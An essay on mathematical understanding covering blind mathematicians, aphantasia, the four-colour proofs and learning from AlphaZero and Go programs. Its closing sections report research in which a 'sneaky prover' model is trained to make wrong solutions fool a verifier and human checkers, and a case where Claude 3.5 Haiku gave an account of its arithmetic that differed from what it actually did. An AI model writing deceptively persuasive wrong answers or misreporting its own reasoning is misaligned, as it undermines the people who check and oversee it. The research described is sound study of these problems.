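The same areas responded as in sighted mathematicians, although in C the response was clear only in the simpler experiment. All three blind mathematicians also used part of the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, which processes vision in sighted people. The researchers suggest that this activity could reflect mental imagery, or that the area could have taken on a related job, such as handling shapes, or a completely new one. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Sighted mathematicians showed no such activity, even though they too found many of the statements easy to visualise, which counts against the mental imagery explanation.

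One person who does advanced mathematics without ever having seen is enough to refute the claim that nobody can. A study of three people is too small to show that blind mathematicians generally do as well as sighted ones, because even a large difference could go unnoticed. Only C, who was born without eyes, had never seen anything. C had the lowest score on the advanced statements, perhaps because C had less mathematical training than the others. C reported no imagery for those statements but vivid imagery for the simpler ones on geometry and trigonometry. Those images cannot have come from remembered sights.

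### People who can see but have no mental images

People with aphantasia cannot form mental images voluntarily, although most of them see normally. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the condition in 2015, and more than 14,000 people then wrote to them, most reporting that they had always had it. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* summarises a 2020 study of these people by Zeman's group. Those with aphantasia were more likely to work in science or mathematics, while those with extremely vivid imagery more often had creative jobs.

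About 0.7 per cent of people get the lowest possible score on the standard imagery questionnaire. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye*, a 2025 study of college students, gives the prevalence of aphantasia as 2 to 5 per cent. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) notes that the term also covers people whose imagery is very weak.

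Zeman's study may overstate the link with science, because its participants had chosen to write in, and scientists may be more likely than others to contact a researcher about a newly named condition. Francis Galton asked eminent men to picture their breakfast table and similarly concluded in 1880 that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation". William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins repeated his survey with modern scientists in 2006. They found none who lacked imagery completely and very few whose imagery was feeble, and they argued that Galton's data did not support his conclusion.

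There is little reason to think that lacking mental images helps in science, but some people clearly succeed without them. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, helped invent a standard method for producing smooth curved surfaces on a computer. He said in 2019 that he has aphantasia.

Psychologists distinguish object imagery, which represents what a thing looks like, including its colour and texture, from spatial imagery, which represents where its parts are and how they move in relation to each other. Picturing the pattern on your kitchen tiles uses object imagery, while finding the fridge in the dark relies on spatial knowledge. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020) found that people with aphantasia had less vivid memories than others and often had weak imagery in other senses too, but reported roughly normal spatial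 abilities.

A person may do well on a spatial test without having a spatial image. In 2010 Zeman's group described a retired surveyor, known as MX, who had suddenly lost his mental images. He could still tell whether two drawings showed the same solid from different angles. Most people take longer the further they have to turn the solid in their minds, but MX did not, so he was probably using another method. *Spatial Language Processing in the Blind* describes an experiment in which people had to imagine patterns on a grid. Sighted people pictured the grid, while blind people kept track of coordinates, much as players may have kept a tally in the four-dimensional mazes.

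Morin, Saunderson and Catmull are good evidence that people can understand geometry without object imagery. They are much weaker evidence on whether people need spatial intuition, because all three seem to have had plenty of it. A better test would be a successful geometer who had trouble finding the way round a building. Baggett comes closest, since he can't manage complicated shapes, but he isn't a geometer, and he says he sometimes thinks in schematic pictures.

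### Whether to trust the feeling of understanding

Morin was right about the sign in his thesis, but people are often wrong when they feel they have grasped something. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After each of these stages, they rated their original understanding again (Ylikoski, 2009, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*).

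People's first ratings of their own knowledge were around the middle of the scale, according to Cook's interview with the psychologist Steven Sloman, *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings then fell, and many people were shocked at how little they knew. In two of the original studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people.

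One of Keil's explanations is that people confuse what they know with what they could work out by looking at the object. Anyone who looks at a bicycle can see how the chain joins the pedals to the back wheel, so they don't notice that they have never memorised it. A picture can therefore make people overconfident even when it is accurate.

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that scientists and lay people wrongly take the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight, which makes a result seem predictable once people know it. Both biases work just as well with false explanations, so astronomers who thought the Sun went round the Earth presumably felt they understood the heavens.

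Ylikoski replies that critics have questioned the research on general overconfidence that Trout relies on. Keil's experiments don't depend on that research, but they show only that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, which is no reason to give up on understanding itself. For Ylikoski, understanding is the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and the feeling is a fallible signal to stop looking for more information. A supporter of this ability account can accept nearly everything Trout says about the feeling. *Making sense of understanding* (De Regt, 2004) also rejects Trout's conclusion and defends a pragmatic notion of understanding.

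An expert's feeling of understanding may be more reliable than a lay person's. Few people ever have to explain how a zip works, so nothing corrects their impression that they can. Mathematicians have often had proofs that felt right turn out to be wrong. The philosopher Shea thinks it plausible that people's feelings about their inferences roughly track how reliable those inferences are. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted when the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with feedback. Mathematics meets these conditions better than most subjects.

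Expertise doesn't remove the illusion, though. Matthew Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday ones such as how WiFi works. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that most scientists believe they understand more than they do. One of their examples is a question about dice that Isaac Newton answered in the 1690s. Which is most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two sixes from twelve dice, or at least three from eighteen? The chance of throwing no six with six dice is (5/6)⁶, so the chance of at least one is

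1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.665.

The other chances are about 0.619 and 0.597, so the first is the most likely, as Newton correctly calculated. He also argued in words that the player with six dice wins whenever a six comes up, while the player with twelve can throw a six and still win nothing. This argument is invalid, though it sounds convincing, because it would apply equally to counting heads in coin tosses, where it gives the wrong answer. The chance of at least one head in six tosses is 63/64, or 98.4 per cent, while the chance of at least two in twelve is 4,083/4,096, or 99.7 per cent.

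Newton could have found the mistake by trying his explanation on the coins. Mathematicians can test their understanding in the same way, by changing a theorem slightly and seeing if their explanation still works. An argument is harder to test when different people understand different parts of it. Ylikoski points out that scientists constantly depend on colleagues in other specialities, and that their own sense of understanding gives them no access to what those colleagues know.

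## The four-colour theorem and proofs too long to read

Nobody has read the whole of the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976, so mathematicians who accept it depend on a computer much as scientists depend on colleagues in other fields. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, provided that each country is in one piece and countries meeting only at a point don't count as neighbours. Because the theorem is easy to picture and the concepts are simple, the proof is a good test of the third obstacle, length.

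Francis Guthrie suggested the theorem in 1852, and his brother passed it on to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Appel and Haken recount that De Morgan proved that five countries can't all border one another, and that many amateurs have since mistaken this for a proof of the theorem. The map of the United States shows why it isn't one. California, Oregon, Idaho, Utah and Arizona form a ring round Nevada. A ring of five needs three colours, so Nevada needs a fourth, yet no four of these six states all border one another. Similarly, De Morgan's proof didn't rule out a larger map that needs five colours even though no five of its countries all border one another.

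### Kempe's chains

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, devised the basic strategy in 1879. Suppose the theorem is false, and take a map that needs five colours and has as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. Kempe tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

He started by counting. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. Let N be the number of corners, E the number of borders and F the number of countries, with the area outside the map counted as one of them. Each corner has three borders and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. The formula used earlier for the thousand-faced solid, N − E + F = 2, then gives the average number of neighbours per country:

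2E/F = 6 − 12/F

The average number of neighbours is below six, so some country has at most five. If it has two or three, we can colour the rest of the map and then give that country a colour that none of its neighbours has.

Four neighbours take more work. Suppose the smallest counterexample contains a country X with four neighbours. If one of them annexed X, the map would have one country fewer, so four colours would be enough. Colour that map, then make X independent again and leave it blank. If its neighbours use only three colours, X takes the fourth. Otherwise, say that the northern neighbour is red, the eastern blue, the southern green and the western yellow. Starting from the northern neighbour, mark every country that one can reach by stepping only on red and green countries. This is a Kempe chain, and there are two possibilities:

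- The chain does not reach the southern neighbour. Swap red and green throughout the chain. Nothing clashes, because every country bordering the chain is blue or yellow. The northern neighbour is now green, like the southern one, so X can be red.
- The chain reaches the southern neighbour. Together with X, it now contains a closed loop, with the eastern neighbour on one side and the western on the other. A chain of blue and yellow countries that starts in the east therefore can't reach the west. Swap blue and yellow throughout that chain. The eastern neighbour turns yellow, like the western one, so X can be blue.

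Either way, four colours are enough for a map that needs five, which is a contradiction. So the smallest counterexample has no country with four neighbours.

With five neighbours, one of the four colours can appear twice around X, and Kempe made two swaps to free a colour. He missed that the first swap can break up the chain the second relies on. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake 11 years later.

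The chains can still be used to prove that five colours are enough for every map. If five colours are available and X has five neighbours, all of different colours, the same choice between two chains frees one of the colours. Anyone who has followed the case of four neighbours can therefore prove this weaker result.

### From four cases to 1,482

Later mathematicians studied larger groups of countries, called configurations, in place of the single country with five neighbours. A configuration is reducible if an argument like Kempe's shows that it can't occur in the smallest counterexample. A list of configurations is unavoidable if the smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. To prove the theorem, it is enough to find an unavoidable list of reducible configurations.

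Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician, introduced a way of finding unavoidable lists that resembles moving electric charge around. Appel and Haken give a simple example. Assign a charge of 6 − k to each country with k neighbours. By the formula for the average, the charges add up to 12. Kempe had ruled out countries with fewer than five neighbours, so only those with exactly five start with a positive charge, which is 1. Now let each of these pass 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours of its own. The total is still 12, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge:

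- A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if one of its neighbours has five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1, so it needs at least six contributions. Six of the seven countries round it must then have five neighbours each, and some two of those six are next to each other.
- A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and larger countries fall even further short.

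So the map must contain either two adjacent countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours next to one with six. This list is unavoidable, but neither pair is reducible.

Appel and Haken changed their rules for moving charge about 500 times before they had a list that worked. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand and used 1,200 hours of computer time. Their final proof relied on 1,482 reducible configurations.

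The computer tested whether configurations were reducible, and the work grows quickly with the number of countries in the ring around each one. A ring of four has four different colourings, if renaming the colours doesn't count, and only one of them needs a chain. A ring of 14, the largest size in the proof, has 199,291 colourings. The journal's referees checked the movement of charge from Appel and Haken's notes, but used a separate computer program to check the reducible configurations.

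Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997, with 633 configurations, and used computers for both parts. Other lists also work, including the one in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), which has 2,822 configurations, all reducible by the simpler of two standard methods. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues use more than 8,200 in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), and note that every correct proof so far has needed a computer.

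### Gonthier's formal proof

Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running a program again is weak evidence that it is right, because the second run repeats any mistake the programmer made. He had already removed this worry in 2005 by completing a formal proof of the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq, starting from the list of 633 configurations.

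The proof has about 60,000 lines. *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier's report on it, explains that a sceptical reader has to study only about 230 of them. About 30 define maps and neighbours, and about 200 define the real numbers. People can read the rest "for insight or even entertainment", but they don't need to check it because Coq does.

Gonthier proved that a procedure is right whenever it declares a configuration reducible, then had Coq run it on each configuration. He therefore did not have to write out the separate cases, of which a single configuration with a ring of 14 can have about 20 million. He likens this method to 2 + 2 = 4, which Poincaré said one checks rather than proves.

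The result still depends on the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that translated Coq into machine code. None of these was built for the four-colour theorem, and people constantly test them by using them for other work.

### Whether people know the theorem by experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what counts as a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) sets out his argument. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, formalisable in principle, and surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and take it in. Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable, because nobody could work through the computer's part in a lifetime. People trust that part because they trust the machine, and they trust the machine for empirical reasons, as they would a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour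 theorem was the first mathematical proposition known *a posteriori*, that is, from experience.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had made surveyability central to proof decades earlier. He wrote that "a mathematical proof must be perspicuous", and that people call something a proof only if they can easily reproduce it and be certain that it is the same proof. Enayat (2026) stresses in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that a proof need not be short or easy to meet this standard. Wittgenstein also insisted that a calculation is not an experiment. An experiment can give a different result when repeated and still be the same experiment, but a calculation that gives a different result is either a different calculation or a mistake.

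Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko in 1987, using these remarks to conclude that Appel and Haken had found an empirical solution to the problem and had not proved a theorem. This seems too strict. Appel said the computer's part was easy to replicate, since readers could write their own short program and rerun the check. Secco and Pereira add that a description of what the computer did also serves as a rule for doing it. Someone following that rule by hand would be calculating, however long it took.

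Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof does not become a proof in some new sense because Teller can't follow it, and neither does a computer's. Teller is right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was also asking how people know the theorem is true, and relying on a machine may well affect that.

In reply to this part of the argument, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that trusting a computer rests on empirical beliefs, but denied that this was new, because every calculation involves such beliefs. Someone who adds a long column of figures by hand has to believe that they made no mistake. Descartes had a similar worry when he noticed that he often only remembered having understood a proof.

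Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in 1998, arguing that people can know a theorem *a priori* even if they learn it from a computer. He held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, without first having evidence that it is reliable, unless they have a reason not to. People need eyesight to read the printout, but they also need it to read an ordinary proof, and that isn't thought to make geometry an empirical science. Burge's principle is easier to accept for a colleague's word than for a program's output, because most people who trust a program would mention who wrote it and how well others have tested it, which is empirical evidence.

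Detlefsen and Luker's answer fits the history best. Kempe's proof was surveyable, but mathematicians accepted it for 11 years even though it was wrong. People later found several small errors in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was done by hand. The logician Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only *a posteriori*, but adds that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Gonthier's proof, for example, is much less likely to contain a mistake than a long proof that only people have checked.

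### Thurston's reading of the controversy

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston thinks the controversy over the proof reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem or its proof was correct. He compares it with the experience of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

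Some mathematicians had doubts, however. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations. Gonthier also lists scepticism about the programs as one of the main criticisms of the proof.

Thurston also had a personal stake. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example in their criticism of speculative mathematics, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's vision but complained that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published proofs.

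Mathematicians' continued dissatisfaction after 2005 supports Thurston. If they had only wanted certainty, Gonthier's proof should have satisfied them. Yet Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) still uses the theorem as a leading example of a solved problem that leaves mathematicians dissatisfied, perhaps because the argument is too convoluted or gives too little insight into why the theorem is true. Thomas, who helped find the 1997 proof, had already called the result "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998).

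### Understanding the plan without the cases

A reader who has followed Kempe's chains and the movement of charge understands the plan of the proof. They could rebuild it from the idea of a smallest counterexample, so they meet Hamami and Morris's condition for understanding a proof. They also have some of the abilities Avigad looks for, since they can adapt the chains to prove that five colours are enough. Secco and Pereira take a similar distinction from the philosopher Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why steps of that kind are enough. They argue that the four-colour proof is globally surveyable even though part of it is not locally surveyable.

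A reader can understand the plan without knowing why a given configuration is reducible. For a country with four neighbours, the reason is that two chains cannot cross, which takes a minute to explain. For a configuration with a ring of 14, the only reason anyone can give is that every colouring of the ring turned out to lead to one that works. Someone could check a few of these colourings by hand but would learn little about the next configuration.

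In the earlier proof that n² + 3n is always even, the reader can see why there are two cases and why both work. The four-colour proofs use lists of 633, 1,482, 2,822 and more than 8,200 configurations, and the length of these lists is only part of the problem, because nobody knows a general reason why any such list should exist. Every unavoidable list might have contained an irreducible configuration. Heesch had noticed three features that no known reducible configuration had, and configurations without them were very likely to be reducible. These useful rules of thumb gave Appel and Haken an intuitive representation of configurations, because they could judge one without running the program, but nobody had proved that the rules always hold.

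Heawood's work on other surfaces shows what a better explanation might look like. On the surface of a ring doughnut, the formula for corners, borders and countries has 0 in place of 2, so the average number of neighbours is at most six. Some country therefore has six neighbours or fewer, so one of seven colours is always left for it. Seven countries on a doughnut can all border one another, so seven is exactly the number needed. On a flat map, the same counting shows that six colours are enough, and Kempe's chains reduce this to five. Nobody has found a comparably short reason for four. Appel and Haken thought there might never be a proof that a human mind could fully comprehend.

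The newest proof makes some progress on the plan. Earlier proofs showed only that every map contains at least one place where we can simplify the map before colouring it. Inoue and colleagues prove that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they occur even where the charge has evened out to zero. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, calls these places handles. He explains in Nield (2026), *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution*, that a map with ten times as many regions now takes about ten times as long to colour, compared with about a hundred times as long under the previous method. On the ability account, this is a gain in understanding, because people can now do more with the theorem and may be able to extend the method to other surfaces.

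The individual cases are now even harder for a person to check. The computer had to handle more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which it sorted into groups. Inoue and colleagues write that no human needs to look at the configurations, but they intend people to read and understand everything except the running of the programs.

Understanding the plan of a proof is worth much less when the plan is little more than a search. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled how far the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue without any three numbers like 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5², all having the same colour. It can be done up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, which would take a person more than 200,000 years to read. The plan is to split the problem into about a million cases and have a program rule out each one. A reader can understand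 this plan and still have no idea why the colouring fails at 7,825.

Mathematicians have probably learned more from Kempe's mistaken proof than from any table of reducible configurations, since every correct proof of the theorem uses his chains. Enayat cites the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who argued that proofs are valuable for their methods and strategies as well as for the theorems they establish. But people may also learn from the machine's methods. In 1975 Appel and Haken's program for moving charge began to surprise them. They compared it to a chess-playing machine, because it combined the tricks they had given it into strategies often much cleverer than their own.

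## Teaching people what a superhuman chess program knows

Appel and Haken could at least trace their program's strategies back to tricks they had given it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Its moves come with no proof that anyone could check, and what it has learned is stored as numbers in a neural network. A world champion can look at one of its moves and have no idea what it is for. This is the second obstacle, a lack of intuition for the concepts.

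AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position, picks out promising moves and estimates who will win. The search then tries out continuations and chooses a line of play. Inside the network, the position passes through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers.

McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could detect many human chess concepts in these numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could detect concepts such as control of the centre in the early layers of a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for more of the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per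 cent. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

### Finding a concept in the numbers

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in one of the layers of AlphaZero's neural network. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the layer. The sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight, measures how much of the concept a position contains.

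To find a direction, the researchers needed interesting positions. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept the positions from its games where the two disagreed about the best move. The gap was 75 points on Elo, the rating scale chess players use, so the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. AlphaZero probably learned late in its training whatever decides the move in these positions.

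In each position, AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it prefers and others that it considered and rejected. If a concept explains the preference, there should be more of it along the preferred line. Write z⁺ for the layer's numbers after a given move of the preferred line, z⁻ for the numbers after the same move of a rejected line, and v for the weights. Then the weights have to satisfy

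v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move. If the point of the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each, but suppose a layer had only three. After one move, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line gives (4, 1, 1). After two moves, they give (3, 6, 2) and (3, 2, 5). The weights (0, 1, 0) pick out the second number, which is 5 and then 6 on the preferred line, but 1 and then 2 on the rejected one. Many other weights would also separate the two lines. The method looks for the smallest weights that do this, which tends to make most of them zero and so leaves out irrelevant information.

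Some directions found this way are familiar concepts, and others fit only a single position. To filter out the second kind, the researchers looked for other positions where the same direction separates good lines of play from bad ones. They then took a copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in these positions. They trained this copy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned more from them than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. A small set could teach it as much about a concept as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Requiring that the earlier copy had not already learned the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

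The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own. In one of the layers they searched, the grandmasters' positions varied in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's in 8,269. They tried to rebuild each concept twice, first from directions typical of the human games and then from those typical of AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

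An idea counts as "new" here if it is missing from grandmasters' games. Grandmasters may still know the idea but never use it because it looks bad.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first looked for the best move in each position, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions chosen for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

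| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The result is the position the grandmaster was aiming for, except that Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves Black's king less safe. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and continues bringing out pieces. White is better after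 this sacrifice with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

Another puzzle for this concept involves a long regrouping in which White gives up a pawn that was sheltering its king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, but improved from zero out of four on this concept to two out of four. When asked to comment, the grandmaster gave sensible reasons for White's queen move in the second puzzle, such as the square it protects, and called the pawn advance "not natural".

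The concept the two puzzles share is hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is to use short-term tactics against a weakness to gain a long-term advantage, but they admit that this may not capture it. They also point out that any verbal description will sound like ideas people already have, because existing words refer to those ideas. The grandmasters had examples but nobody could tell them the general idea, whereas readers of the four-colour proof can understand its plan without working through its cases.

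On the ability account, finding the right move in a new position is good evidence of understanding. It is less clear that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts, because Schut and colleagues report no control group. The last puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the grandmasters may have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange-looking move. The researchers mention this second possibility and reply that top players search for surprising ideas anyway. That reply seems inadequate, because anyone who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions has a good reason to look harder for the next one. For the copy of AlphaZero, the researchers used training on random positions as a control. They could have added a control for the humans by having a few more grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They call the study a proof of concept.

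### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Far more evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. From 2017, professionals could study with free superhuman programs.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of these programs, KataGo, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game. If KataGo's top-rated move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 49 per cent, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. The scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

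Players also departed from previously played sequences of moves earlier in the game, and did so with better results. Before 2016, the first move to depart from them scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was less than 0.1, even though the other moves had improved by 0.6.

These gains are small, but they add up. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so saving 0.6 percentage points on each would be worth about 18 percentage points by KataGo's estimate. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, nonetheless argues in the blog *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data show a minimal effect on human performance. A fairer worry is that players both learn from KataGo and are scored by it, so they can score well just by playing like it. But KataGo beats everyone, so playing like it is presumably a good idea.

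Some evidence suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. But military service may have limited the soldiers' practice in other ways.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had improved by memorising KataGo's moves. The improvement remained when they excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

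Go professionals certainly learn from programs partly by copying them. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as a program. But in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined more than 118,000 games from four centuries and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves.

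The middle of the game has changed in a way that is harder to copy. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. Professionals now leave more of these connected fights unresolved than before 2016, as the strongest programs do. Simple habits, such as how far each move is from the last one, don't explain the difference. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Although professionals now enter these positions more often, they haven't learned to handle them as the programs do. They make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while the programs in the comparison seem to keep their error rates low.

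None of this shows that players have learned the reasons for the moves. Someone can stop memorising and still have only a feel for what the program would play, which is roughly how professionals describe it. One told Michelle Kim, for *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), that learning from AI is "less about rationally thinking through each move" than about developing an intuition. According to the article, top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves, and they train to replicate the moves as closely as they can even when they don't understand the reasoning behind them.

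An intuition of this sort can be very useful. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which is roughly equal to one extra move at the start. He had prepared carefully, but KataGo's third move in the first game was so unexpected that, he said, all his preparation was gone, and he lost. The Chinese newspaper report that describes this, 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), adds that 37.5 per cent of his moves match a program's suggestion, against an average of 28.5 per cent. Lantz recounts in *Go Lives* that Shin then won the other two games, which he can hardly have done from memory.

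Go professionals seem to judge moves much as Morin, the blind geometer, judged the sign in his thesis. A colleague could confirm Morin's answer by calculation, but usually only a stronger program can confirm a Go player's feeling about a difficult move.

### Solutions written for a weaker reader

Puzzles suit chess teaching because grandmasters are used to learning from examples. Most people would rather have an explanation in words, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that superhuman models can now justify their actions in English. But a fluent explanation can be wrong, and a reader who could reliably spot the errors might not need the model.

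Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a language model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. They worked at OpenAI and used school mathematics problems, whose answers were known. The training goes round in a loop:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
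3. A sneaky prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

Because of the sneaky prover, the verifier has to learn what separates correct from incorrect, and the helpful prover has to make that difference visible. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful one could succeed with whatever style the verifier happened to rate highly.

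As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. People got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training progressed, although it had never trained against a person. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training had made good solutions clearer, but it had also made bad ones more convincing to the human readers, who had not kept learning from their mistakes as the verifier had.

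A model rewarded only for correct answers was more accurate than one that also had to satisfy the verifier, but its solutions were harder to follow. Developers who want the most accurate model therefore have a reason to accept less readable solutions.

In mathematics, a proof assistant's kernel could serve as the verifier, and it would reject any invalid step, however persuasive. But it also accepts tangled proofs as long as they are valid, so training against it wouldn't teach a model to write for people. The small verifier is useful because it has limits somewhat like ours. How far this carries over from school problems to research is uncertain, and Poincaré's complaint about steps that seem arbitrary could apply even to a solution that is easy to check.

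### Whether the explanation has to be the real reason

The simplified explanation a model gives people may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is correct arithmetic but not what the model had done.

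The same doubt arises for AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues write that, mathematically, it chooses one line over another because the estimated value is higher, and that many conceptual explanations may fit that choice. A direction that separates good lines from bad ones might play no part in the choice. People who studied the moves afterwards came up with the explanation about luring a pawn to h6.

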